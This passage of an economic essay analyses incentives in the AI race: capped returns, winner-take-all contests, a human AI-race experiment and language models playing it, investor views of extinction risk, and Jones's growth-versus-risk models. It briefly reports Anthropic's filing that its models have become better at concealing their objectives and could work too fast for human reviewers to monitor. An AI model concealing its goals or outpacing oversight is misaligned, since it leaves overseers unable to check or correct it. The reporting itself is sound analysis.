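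In late 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's full control of the company and lifted at least some of the caps. A $6.6 billion funding round reportedly depended on OpenAI removing the cap within two years. AI researchers, former staff and others protested, and in May 2025 OpenAI revised the plan so that the nonprofit would keep some control. When it completed the restructuring that October, OpenAI announced that all shareholders now owned ordinary stock that grows in value with the company. The caps therefore seem to be gone, although Weiss notes that OpenAI did not quite say so.

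Critics had complained that the caps were too high to matter. Weiss suggests that they must have mattered if investors pushed for their removal.

### Romeo and Juliette

Weiss doubts that caps on returns make investors care more about safety. In a hypothetical case, an AI start-up called Alpha has an expected sale value of $100 million, and Romeo and Juliette each own half. Only Romeo's return is capped, and either owner can veto a safety decision.

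Alpha's managers propose a safety feature that would benefit society. It has a 50% chance of raising Alpha's value to $120 million, for example by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of preventing too few lawsuits to cover its cost, which would lower Alpha's value to $90 million. On average, the feature adds $5 million to Alpha's value and Juliette gains $2.5 million, so she supports it, but Romeo's view depends on the cap.

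| Romeo's cap ($ million) | Payout if the feature pays off ($ million) | Payout if it does not ($ million) | Average change from the feature ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | −2.5 |
| 500 | 60 | 45 | +2.5 |

With a cap of $500 million, Romeo has the same incentive as Juliette. With a cap of $5 million, he has no financial interest in the decision, so even a slight concern for the public would lead him to support the feature. With a cap of $50 million, which is what he already expects to receive, he can lose from the feature but can't gain. He will oppose it unless he cares enough about society to accept the loss.

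This result depends on the feature making Alpha's value less certain. Safety work can also make the value more certain, as insurance does. Suppose Alpha is instead equally likely to be worth $140 million or $60 million, and a different feature would guarantee a value of $98 million. Juliette's average payout would fall from $50 million to $49 million, so she would oppose the feature. Romeo, with his payout capped at $50 million, would receive either $50 million or $30 million without the feature, an average of $40 million, and $49 million with it, so he would support it. A cap therefore encourages safety work that protects the company's existing value and discourages safety work whose benefit to the company is uncertain.

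Weiss's other objection is that many shareholders can profit in ways that a cap does not limit. Deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% gave financial returns priority over strategic aims such as early access to technology. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have hired the staff of struggling AI start-ups and paid to license their technology without buying the companies. A shareholder who wants early access to the technology, or who sells the company computers or electricity, may press for faster research regardless of any cap.

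### What a cap can do about tail risk

In the example of the hurrying lab from the discussion of liability, a cap on the owners' total returns changes their choice only if it is below about $1.053 trillion, slightly more than the $1 trillion they would earn by being careful. Without a cap, they hurry because speed, with a 95% chance of $1.2 trillion and a 5% chance of nothing, is worth $1.14 trillion on average. A cap of $1.1 trillion lowers that average to $1.045 trillion, so they still hurry. A cap of $1 trillion lowers it to $950 billion, so they choose caution.

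A cap also gives whoever receives the excess something like a call option. With a cap of $1 trillion, a nonprofit that receives everything above the cap gets nothing if the lab is cautious and an average of $190 billion if the lab hurries. OpenAI's nonprofit was in this position, and it controlled the company. Most of its directors held no equity and all had a duty to its mission, so they may not have acted on this incentive. But a board that believed it could do a lot of good with the money would have had a reason to hurry.

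A cap on returns doesn't make owners pay for any of the harm, as liability or a fee for dangerous training runs would. They choose caution only because a catastrophe would also destroy the company, and the company may survive if courts fail to hold it responsible.

A cap on returns can even encourage haste if caution threatens the company's survival. Suppose the owners can receive at most $500 billion, and a cautious lab has a 10% chance of losing so much business to a faster rival that it becomes worthless. Caution is then worth $450 billion to the owners on average, while moving fast, which carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, is worth $475 billion.

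## Winner-take-all markets: when only first place pays

A company can have a reason to gamble even without debt, venture investors or stock options. If the market pays only whoever comes first, a company heading for second place has little to lose. It gains from any plan that gives it some chance of winning, even one that makes its product worse on average. A company in the lead has a reason to avoid such gambles.

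### A prize for rank

Suppose buyers want only the better of two products, and the winner earns 1,000. The rival's product will score 100. A developer that is behind can choose a safe plan that scores 90, or a bold one that has a 25% chance of scoring 120 and otherwise scores about 67. A developer that is ahead of the same rival can choose a safe plan that scores 110, or a bold one that is equally likely to score 140 or 80.

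| | Average score | Chance of beating 100 | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard, safe plan | 90 | 0% | 0 |
| Laggard, bold plan | 80 | 25% | 250 |
| Leader, safe plan | 110 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Leader, bold plan | 110 | 50% | 500 |

The laggard can win only with its bold plan, even though that plan lowers its average score. The leader's bold plan halves its chance of winning without changing its average score.

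The leader would choose the bold plan if it instead held a call option on its score with a strike of 100. The option would pay 10 under the safe plan and either 40 or nothing under the bold one, an average of 20. But a prize for rank pays the same whether the company wins by 10 points or by 40. Under such a prize, variance helps a company that is behind and hurts one that is ahead.

A prize can be enormous without having this effect. If each company earned 10 for every point it scored, the laggard would earn 900 from the safe plan and an average of 800 from the bold one, so it would choose the safe plan. Multiplying all the payments by a thousand would not change its choice.

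In most markets, second place is worth something, but less than first. Suppose first place is worth 1,000 and second place 400, and the company in second place is considering a bold plan with a one-in-four chance of taking first. If failure would force it out of the market with nothing, it would get an average of 250 by gambling and 400 by playing safe. It would gamble only if second place were worth less than 250. If it would keep second place after a failed gamble, it would take the risk, because failure would leave it no worse off than playing safe.

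### The number of rivals and the shape of the gamble

The laggard in the example knows what its rival will score. If the rivals' results are uncertain too, the best gamble depends on how many rivals there are.

Economists had long supposed that winner-take-all contests such as patent races favour risk-takers. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) examined this idea in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, using a mathematical model of evolution. Players inherit a strategy from their parent and compete in groups. The highest scorer in each group produces all of that group's offspring.

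Their examples include three strategies with the same average score of 1:

- The safe strategy always scores 1.
- The moderate gamble scores 1.5 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise.
- The long shot scores 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise.

When two players compete, the moderate gamble beats the safe strategy two-thirds of the time, and the safe strategy beats the long shot two-thirds of the time. The long shot beats the moderate gamble five-ninths of the time. More variance can therefore help or hurt, depending on which strategy the opponent chooses.

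The long shot does much better against many competitors. Against nine players using the safe strategy, it would win a third of the time, whereas each of ten equal players would win a tenth of the time. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that in large enough groups, evolution favours the strategy with the best chance of reaching the highest scores, however badly it does otherwise. If the whole population competes in a single contest, that strategy is sure to prevail only if it can reach scores that are impossible for its competitors.

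Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the results for small groups are more relevant to them. A developer slightly behind one strong rival should want a good chance of narrowly overtaking it, which a project with a small chance of a major breakthrough may not offer. The model also suggests that risk-taking companies could fill a market without any of them deliberately choosing risk, if cautious companies disappear and new ones imitate the winners.

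Competitors also choose how hard to work. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) studies a contest in which each competitor chooses both the average and the spread of their results. In the only equilibrium, they take too much risk and make little effort. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) explains that when all competitors take large risks, luck largely decides the winner and extra effort hardly changes anyone's chances, so they have little reason to work hard.

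Hvide found that a prize for the most moderate result would produce more effort and less risk. An employer could reward staff this way, but customers are unlikely to pay the most for a moderately good AI model.

*Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) is more favourable to winner-take-all contests. It asks how an organiser should divide a fixed sum among contestants who choose both their effort and their risk. Under a wide range of costs, giving everything to the winner produces the most effort. A winner-take-all market could therefore get more work out of companies than a market that shared the same profits among them, while still encouraging them to gamble. The paper did not compare winner-take-all prizes with a prize for moderation, so its result doesn't contradict the case for one.

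### Leaders and laggards

Research takes years, and companies can often see who is ahead and change their plans. In *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, Cabral (2003) modelled a race with no fixed end, in which companies repeatedly choose between a low-variance and a high-variance way of advancing. Under certain conditions in this model, the leader plays safe and the laggard gambles, as a losing sports team does late in a match. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* similarly found that, in a two-stage race, the follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two research paths that require the same effort on average.

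This prediction does not hold in every race. When neither company is far ahead, both may gamble, and a company that is too far behind may give up. In the model in *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), the follower stays in the contest only if it is close enough to catch up with a risky move. Without such a move, even a tiny lead would make the follower quit, so the chance to gamble can prolong a race that would otherwise end early.

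A laggard can also improve its chances by working on something different from the leader. Suppose the leader's approach is equally likely to score 140 or 80, and the laggard would score 20 less with the same approach. If the laggard copies the leader, both companies have good or bad luck together. The laggard scores 120 when the leader scores 140, and 60 when the leader scores 80, so it never wins.

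If the laggard chooses an unrelated approach with the same odds, it wins a quarter of the time, when its own approach succeeds and the leader's fails. It would win just as often if the unrelated approach scored only 110 on success and 50 on failure. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) shows that laggards may therefore choose a less promising path because it is different. On average, this choice leaves them further behind.

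An AI developer that followed this reasoning might bet its research budget on an unusual design for its models.

### People playing an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a contest. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the study. Each person ran an imaginary company racing against one other player.

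In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

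A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the proportion of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players who lost the race faced no setback.

| Maximum risk of setback | How often players chose Unsafe | Average earnings if both always choose Safe | Average earnings if both always choose Unsafe |
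|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

In the two riskier versions, a pair of players would earn much more if both always chose Safe, but each is strongly tempted to get slightly ahead. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and it raises the player's average earnings from 59 to about 99.

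Before collecting their data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They found no difference. A separate test of how much risk players liked to take didn't predict their choices in the race.

Players chose Unsafe more often in the 10% version, but this comparison is less reliable because the researchers added that version later and about 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two versions.

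Most clearly, people chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to choose it more often than those ahead, as contest theory predicts, but the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed. In their fullest analysis, being behind went with more Unsafe choices when both players had just chosen Safe, but this result was barely statistically significant and lost significance when they left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimate was reversed, with being behind linked to fewer Unsafe choices. One likely reason is that people who keep choosing Unsafe tend to get ahead.

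The rules also gave losing players an extra reason to choose Unsafe, since only a winner could suffer a setback. A real developer in second place could still cause an accident. Unlike the bold plan in the earlier example, Unsafe always moves the player faster, so the game makes players choose between safety and speed. It doesn't measure how much uncertainty people will accept in their research.

The experiment shows that many people will accept a large risk to themselves in a race, even when both players would do better by being careful. It can't show that the prize for first place caused this, because every player competed for the same prize and Unsafe paid more than Safe in each round, whatever the opponent did. To isolate the effect of rank, researchers would need a comparison group in which each player's prize grew with their own progress. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier tournament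 experiments in which people often took more risk when a contest was closer to winner-take-all or when they were unlikely to win. These results support the theory more directly, but they come from people playing for small sums who didn't have to consider directors, regulators and customers, as a company does.

### Language models playing the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73–83% for the three Gemini models. The human average was 56%.

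The models did not respond consistently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt gave it a risk-seeking character, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. When the prompt gave GPT-5.4-nano no character, it chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position.

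Prompts affected the models' choices far more than position did. Changing the character assigned in the prompt from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Pham and colleagues also tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The results are poor evidence about how AI companies behave, and we can't tell from them whether the other models were thinking strategically.

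### Reasons to expect one winner in AI

A developer spends heavily to train a frontier model before any customer pays for it. The company with the most customers can spread this cost most thinly, and it can learn from how they use the model. Google and Microsoft can also add AI to products that people already use. These advantages make it hard for a small company to catch up, but several large companies have them, so the market could end up with a few big sellers instead of one.

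The strongest reason to expect a single winner is that AI could speed up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is giving its models a growing share of its development work. If this goes far enough, it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic says it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, though probably not yet twice as fast.

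In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's October filing to investors, the core of the company's business plan is to have AI automate AI research, which it calls "closing the loop", and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. This is good evidence that Anthropic regards automated research as decisive, but weaker evidence that only one company can succeed at it, since several companies could develop the technology and survive even if none could survive without it.

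Faster research can widen the leader's advantage in ability without lengthening its lead in time. Suppose two labs follow the same path six months apart, and research doubles in speed once a lab's AI reaches a certain level. In the six months before the second lab reaches that level, the first makes what would have been a year's progress at the old pace, so the gap in ability doubles. But the second lab can then also work twice as fast, so it needs only six months to reach the first lab's current level and is still six months behind.

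To win outright, the first lab has to use its wider lead to stop the second from following. For example, it might take so many customers that investors refuse to pay for the second lab's next computers. Rivals can follow sooner by copying methods the leader has shown to work.

### What happened in 2026

Contest theory predicts that leaders and laggards will behave differently, but the lead in AI has been changing hands. In late May investors valued Anthropic above OpenAI for the first time. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as a former underdog that had overtaken its rival in several areas. OpenAI had reportedly missed some of its own revenue and user targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

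In Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic was the one struggling by the third quarter. Users disliked several of its models, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Yet Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in three months. If the market paid only the leader, a company falling behind would not have grown so quickly.

AI companies can clearly attract many customers without being the only winner, but it is less clear that several of them can earn enough to repay their investors. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in that quarter, but that figure excludes some costs, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have made operating losses.

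Many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little notice. When customers can switch this easily, the company with the best model can win them quickly, which makes first place more valuable. But it can lose them just as quickly when a rival releases a better model, and a lead that may last only a few months is a poor reason to risk the whole company.

Price competition also limits what the winner earns. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leading private ones. A customer who doesn't need the newest abilities can use an older or open model, so even a clear leader can charge a high price only for what its rivals can't yet do.

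Stock market values are harder to interpret because the same prices fit two different views of the payoffs. Anthropic's peak value of nearly $2.2 trillion and OpenAI's asking price of $1.25 trillion might measure what first and second place will earn. Second place would then be worth more than half as much as first, and the laggard in the earlier example would play safe. Or investors might expect a single winner to be worth $5 trillion, and give Anthropic a 44% chance of being that winner and OpenAI a 25% chance.

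The AI market of late 2026 offers a very large prize, and companies behind the leaders can still win a substantial share of the business. Automated research could change this, but so far the leaders have not shut out their closest rivals.

### Believing in the prize

A company acts on the prize it expects, which may differ from the actual prize. Suppose second place is worth 400, but the laggard's managers think it is worth only 100. They will take the bold plan, which is worth 250 on average, and give up a guaranteed 400. Managers who wrongly believe a market is winner-take-all can therefore gamble just as they would in a real one, and waste more of the owners' money.

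Some of Anthropic's statements suggest that it thinks falling behind would be very damaging. In June it supported a pause in AI development, but only if several well-funded labs in different countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). It also warned investors in its S-1 filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026). A company that thought second place was worth nothing would have a financial reason to refuse to stop alone. But so would one that feared losing customers, and a company that thought its rivals were less careful might refuse even if it didn't care about profit.

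Companies may also misjudge their position. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* shows that competitors who each wrongly believe they are the favourite can take less risk than well-informed ones, because they want to protect a lead they don't have. An AI developer might take less risk if it overestimated its models, and more if it became convinced a rival was about to automate research.

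Investors' beliefs can help create a winner-take-all market. If investors decide that only the leader will earn much, they may stop funding the company in second place. That company could not then pay for the computers it needs to catch up, even if customers would have supported both companies.

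## Business risk, bankruptcy and extinction compared

Premise 4 of the argument is that the strategies with the widest range of possible profits also carry more tail risk. But a strategy can increase the variability of a company's profits, the risk that the company goes bankrupt, or the risk that its technology kills everyone, including its owners, without increasing the other two.

Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion is considering three strategies, each of which would raise its average value to $1.1 trillion. The table shows the spread of outcomes as a standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

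| Strategy | Possible values of the lab ($ billion) | Standard deviation ($ billion) | Chance of bankruptcy | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on an unusual research idea | 2,000 or 200, equally likely | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign a huge computing contract | 1,375 (80%) or 0 (20%) | 550 | 20% | 0 |
| Shorten safety testing | 1,111 (99%) or 0 (1%) | 111 | 0 | 1% |

Shortening the testing is the only one of the three strategies that could end in catastrophe. An investor who dislikes variance would still choose it, while one who likes variance would choose the research bet, which kills nobody.

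These numbers are illustrative, and a real research bet could be dangerous too. But premise 4 needs evidence about the particular decisions AI developers make, because it doesn't follow from the arithmetic of options.

### Steady profits that hide a tail risk

Finance offers a precedent for companies that look safe while running a small risk of disaster. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), the economist Raghuram Rajan argued that changes in finance had increased risk-taking as well as the ability to spread risk. In a speech that year, available from the IMF (2015), he explained that investment managers have convex pay and want to outperform other managers. One way to do so is to take concealed tail risks, which let them outperform most of the time but in rare cases cause a severe loss.

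Suppose a manager's strategy earns 2% more than rivals in a normal year but has a 5% chance each year of losing half the fund. The manager beats the rivals in about 19 years out of 20 and has a 60% chance of getting through a decade without such a loss. Yet on average the strategy costs clients 0.6% a year.

An AI developer could do something similar by skipping safety tests. If this created a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the developer would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. During that time it would release models sooner than careful rivals, and its profits might look just as steady as theirs.

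In Rajan's account, managers take on hidden tail risk because it helps them look better than their peers, whether or not they prefer higher variance. This suggests that payoffs could lead to catastrophe in a different way from the one in premise 4. The problem may also be harder to correct in AI, because investors can learn from a crash that ruins some funds and spares others, but extinction would leave no one to learn from it.

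### Decisions that raise profits and danger together

Payoffs can encourage catastrophe only if some of the most profitable strategies are also among the most dangerous. The economist Charles Jones expects this overlap, suggesting in *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper, 2023; journal version, 2024) that AI is most likely to threaten human survival if it is powerful enough to transform living standards.

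Automating AI research fits this description best. It could give a developer a decisive lead, and the range of business outcomes is wide. But Anthropic acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. The company warned investors that its models increasingly do its research, including its safety research, so a misbehaving model could undermine that work. Nolan reports that the company also said its models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may make it harder to measure whether they behave as intended. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called a race towards self-improving AI risky and favours voluntary steps and binding rules to slow it down, according to Fortune (2026).

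Giving AI agents more freedom to act is another plausible case. Customers will pay more for an agent that can finish a job without supervision, but its mistakes are harder to catch. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic warned models could work too fast for human reviewers to monitor.

Releasing a model early or shortening its tests can also bring in more money while increasing the danger. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. A company that wants only the highest average profit may therefore have a reason to hurry, and so may one that dislikes business risk, since haste can also make profits steadier.

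### How investors treat extinction

A share pays nothing if the company goes bankrupt or if everyone dies. The hurrying lab from the earlier example is worth $1.2 trillion if all goes well. Its 5% risk lowers its average value to $1.14 trillion, whether the risk is of ordinary bankruptcy or human extinction.

Investors may even have less reason to mark down the shares for a risk of extinction than for a risk of bankruptcy. Suppose an investor can buy either the lab's shares or government bonds. If the lab goes bankrupt, the bonds still pay, but if everyone dies, nobody can spend the money from either investment. With a 5% risk of extinction, the lab is still worth $1.2 trillion in every future in which the investor is alive, so the risk gives them no reason to prefer the bonds. With a 5% risk of bankruptcy, an investor who cared only about average returns would consider the lab worth the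 same as $1.14 trillion in bonds.

Analysts' statements are consistent with this reasoning. For *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked several of them about the danger in September, after Anthropic insiders had warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity. Naveen Sarma of the rating agency S&P answered "No" when asked whether they cared, and said the question did not usually come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said they focused on revenue. He thought the danger could, if anything, help AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves.

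Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was much more worried about operational or security failures, such as the faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that wiped out a good part of its market value. The investor Paul Kedrosky said opinions varied widely, but the fear he described was financial: talk of doom might lead the White House to take a stake in the company.

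These answers don't show whether investors think extinction is very unlikely or just see no way to protect their money from it. Either way, they have little reason to pay more for a company that works to prevent extinction, though they do have reason to value work that prevents a failure like CrowdStrike's.

In its October filing, quoted earlier, Anthropic warned investors of existential risk if developers did not build and operate advanced AI with appropriate safeguards. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic attributed this concern to people inside the company as well as to outside researchers, regulators and others. Anthropic also admitted that its own safeguards are incomplete and may fail. By Mills's figures, the filing's warnings about all kinds of risk ran to 69,800 words, more than four times as many as in Meta's filing.

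Securities law requires companies to disclose risks, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks extinction is. Mowshowitz argues that the filing plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and presenting most problems of controlling AI as ordinary technical ones. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing counts harms only as possible costs to Anthropic and leaves out the damage the company's products could do to everyone else.

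Investors still bought the shares in November's record sale. Senator Elizabeth Warren had objected to the listing because of the existential risk and because a failure could damage retirement savings and the financial system, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Rules that protect shareholders' money can help limit the financial damage but do little about the existential risk.

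### What a founder would risk for more money

A founder is much worse off after extinction than after bankruptcy, even though their shares are worthless in both cases. Suppose a strategy would raise a founder's wealth from $10 billion to $12 billion but might kill everyone. These sums are realistic, since the shares that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away were worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). They pledged 80% of their equity, so they owned an average of about $20 billion each and would keep about $4 billion.

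Let *p* be the chance that the strategy kills everyone, and *u* the founder's satisfaction, with wealth in billions of dollars. The founder accepts the strategy if:

(1 − *p*) · *u*(12) + *p* · *u*(death) ≥ *u*(10)

The largest risk they will accept is therefore:

*p** = [*u*(12) − *u*(10)] / [*u*(12) − *u*(death)]

A founder who cares only about expected wealth, and treats death as having no money, would accept a risk of death of up to 2/12, or 16.7%. But most people gain less satisfaction from an extra billion dollars when they already have ten billion than when they have little. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction. If the founder has this utility and considers death as bad as being left with $10,000, the limit falls to ln(1.2) / ln(1,200,000), or about 1.3%.

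This calculation assumes that the founder cares only about their own wealth and survival, is sure of getting the $12 billion if they survive, and would face no danger from AI if they refused. The limit depends only modestly on how bad death is assumed to be. It is 0.8% if death is as bad as being left with $1, and 1.9% if death is as bad as being left with $1 million.

The size of the gain and the curvature of utility matter much more. The last column of the table uses a more sharply curved utility function, in which each doubling of wealth adds half as much satisfaction as the previous doubling.

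| Wealth without and with the gamble | Limit counting only money | Limit with logarithmic utility | Limit with sharper curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion or $12 billion | 16.7% | 1.3% | 1 in 6 million |
| $10 billion or $100 billion | 90% | 14% | 1 in 1.1 million |
| $1 million or $10 billion | 99.99% | 67% | 1% |

Money is therefore a weak reason for a founder who is already very rich to risk their life, unless they care about little besides money. It could be a much stronger reason for someone who hasn't yet made a fortune, such as a new founder or a junior employee. But a start-up never offers anyone a guaranteed $10 billion, so the last row exaggerates the temptation.

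A founder who plans to give their wealth away may value each extra billion almost equally, as explained in the discussion of pledges. This doesn't make the founder willing to accept a 16.7% risk of extinction. The people the founder hopes to help would die too, so those recipients would lose far more than the donation.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that another Anthropic employee put the chance of extinction above 10%. These estimates cover AI development by everyone, and rivals might create much of the danger whatever Anthropic did, so the estimates don't measure how much risk Anthropic's founders think they are adding.

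But suppose a founder with $10 billion believed their company's haste added a 10% chance of extinction. With logarithmic utility, they would need to expect about $46 billion in return. A founder who accepted that risk for less would have to be unusually indifferent to death or have a motive other than money.

### Growth against existential risk

Jones asks how much danger a whole society should accept in return for faster growth. In the first of two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but also creates a yearly hazard rate of extinction. Society should keep using it as long as:

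*δ* · *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*

Here *δ* is the hazard rate, *g* is the growth rate, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption, *c*. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and that consumption is about $40,000 per person, so *v* is about 6.

If the hazard rate is 1%, society should use AI until *v* reaches 10. How long this takes depends on *γ*, which measures how sharply the utility function curves. With *γ* = 1 (logarithmic utility), *v* rises so slowly that society uses AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the cumulative chance of extinction is one in three. With *γ* = 2, the sharper curve in the founder example, society stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the cumulative chance of extinction is 4%.

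If the hazard rate is 2%, the limit on *v* is 5. This is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility. Jones chose both hazard rates purely for illustration.

In the second model, society either continues with 2% growth or accepts a one-time risk of extinction from AI in return for faster growth. Jones also considers a version in which AI halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk society should accept.

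| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because utility has an upper limit. On Jones's scale, death is worth 0, an average American's present life is worth 6, and a life with infinite consumption is worth 7. Someone who would otherwise stay at 6 forever would accept up to a one-in-seven chance of death, or about 14%, to reach 7. But once Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth would provide half of this gain anyway, so the maximum acceptable risk falls to 7.1%.

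Jones's model also implies that rich people should be less willing than poor people to gamble their lives on growth, because they gain less from higher consumption and have a more comfortable life to lose. On this reasoning, a self-interested AI billionaire should want more caution than the average person does.

The people who decide whether to deploy transformative AI may not have average preferences, however. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the possibility that they will be a few individuals with exceptionally low aversion to risk, including existential risk. It suggests representing this case with a *γ* of 1 or less. Utility then has no upper limit, and in Jones's model society would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

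The same study warns that such models use a single number to describe both how people trade consumption now against consumption later and how willing humanity is to risk extinction. People might be very cautious about extinction even if they are relaxed about when they consume. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse would accept less risk than the table allows.

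### Longer lives

Some people hope that AI will extend their own lives, which could make them accept much more danger. Anthropic wrote in its filing that well-managed AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach. In Jones's model with *γ* = 2, doubling life expectancy raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life offset the risk of death directly, while extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

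Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk of extinction if AI doesn't extend lives, but raises it if AI does. When Jones discounts the future less, the acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if life expectancy stays the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI doubles life expectancy, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too.

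But Jones compares using the AI with never using it, whereas a developer usually decides whether to release a model now or after more work. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose AI will eventually let people live for centuries, and someone has a 1% chance of dying in any year before then. Waiting a year gives them a 1% chance of missing the benefit, so they would accept about a 1% risk of extinction to avoid the delay. To avoid an extra month of safety testing, they would accept less than 0.1%. A seriously ill founder with a 10% yearly chance of dying would accept about ten times as much risk to avoid the same delay.

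## Models of an AI race in which a catastrophe ends every firm

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is one of the first formal models of an AI race. Several teams compete to be the first to build an advanced AI, and a team that takes more care is less likely to cause a catastrophe but also less likely to win. Polborn explains in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) that the danger depends on how careful the winning team was, because only one team succeeds. More recent models keep the trade-off between care and speed but differ on whether greater danger would slow the race.

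A small example helps explain the disagreement. Suppose two labs compete for a market worth 1,000. If both are careful, or both hurry, they split it equally. If only one hurries, it takes the whole market. If either lab hurries, a catastrophe may also leave both worthless. The table shows what one lab is worth on average.

| Rival's choice | Lab's choice | Worth at 40% risk | Worth at 60% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
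| Careful | Careful | 500 | 500 |
| Careful | Hurries | 600 | 400 |
| Hurries | Careful | 0 | 0 |
| Hurries | Hurries | 300 | 200 |

At a 40% risk of catastrophe, each lab does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both hurry, and each is worth 300 instead of the 500 it would be worth if both were careful. At a 60% risk, a lab does better by hurrying only if its rival hurries, so the labs will be careful if they trust each other and race if they don't.

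### The most reckless player

In Polborn's model, each player decides how tightly to restrain a dangerous technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger in a later contest for a prize, but if any player loosens them past an unknown limit, a catastrophe hits every player. A player who is more cautious than the most reckless one gives up strength without reducing the danger. In equilibrium, everyone therefore chooses the same level of restraint, which depends only on the preferences of the player who most wants to win.

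The number of players matters too. Weighed against the loss from a catastrophe, that player's gain from loosening its restraints slightly is proportional to:

(*N* − 1)*w* / [*N*(*N* + *w*)]

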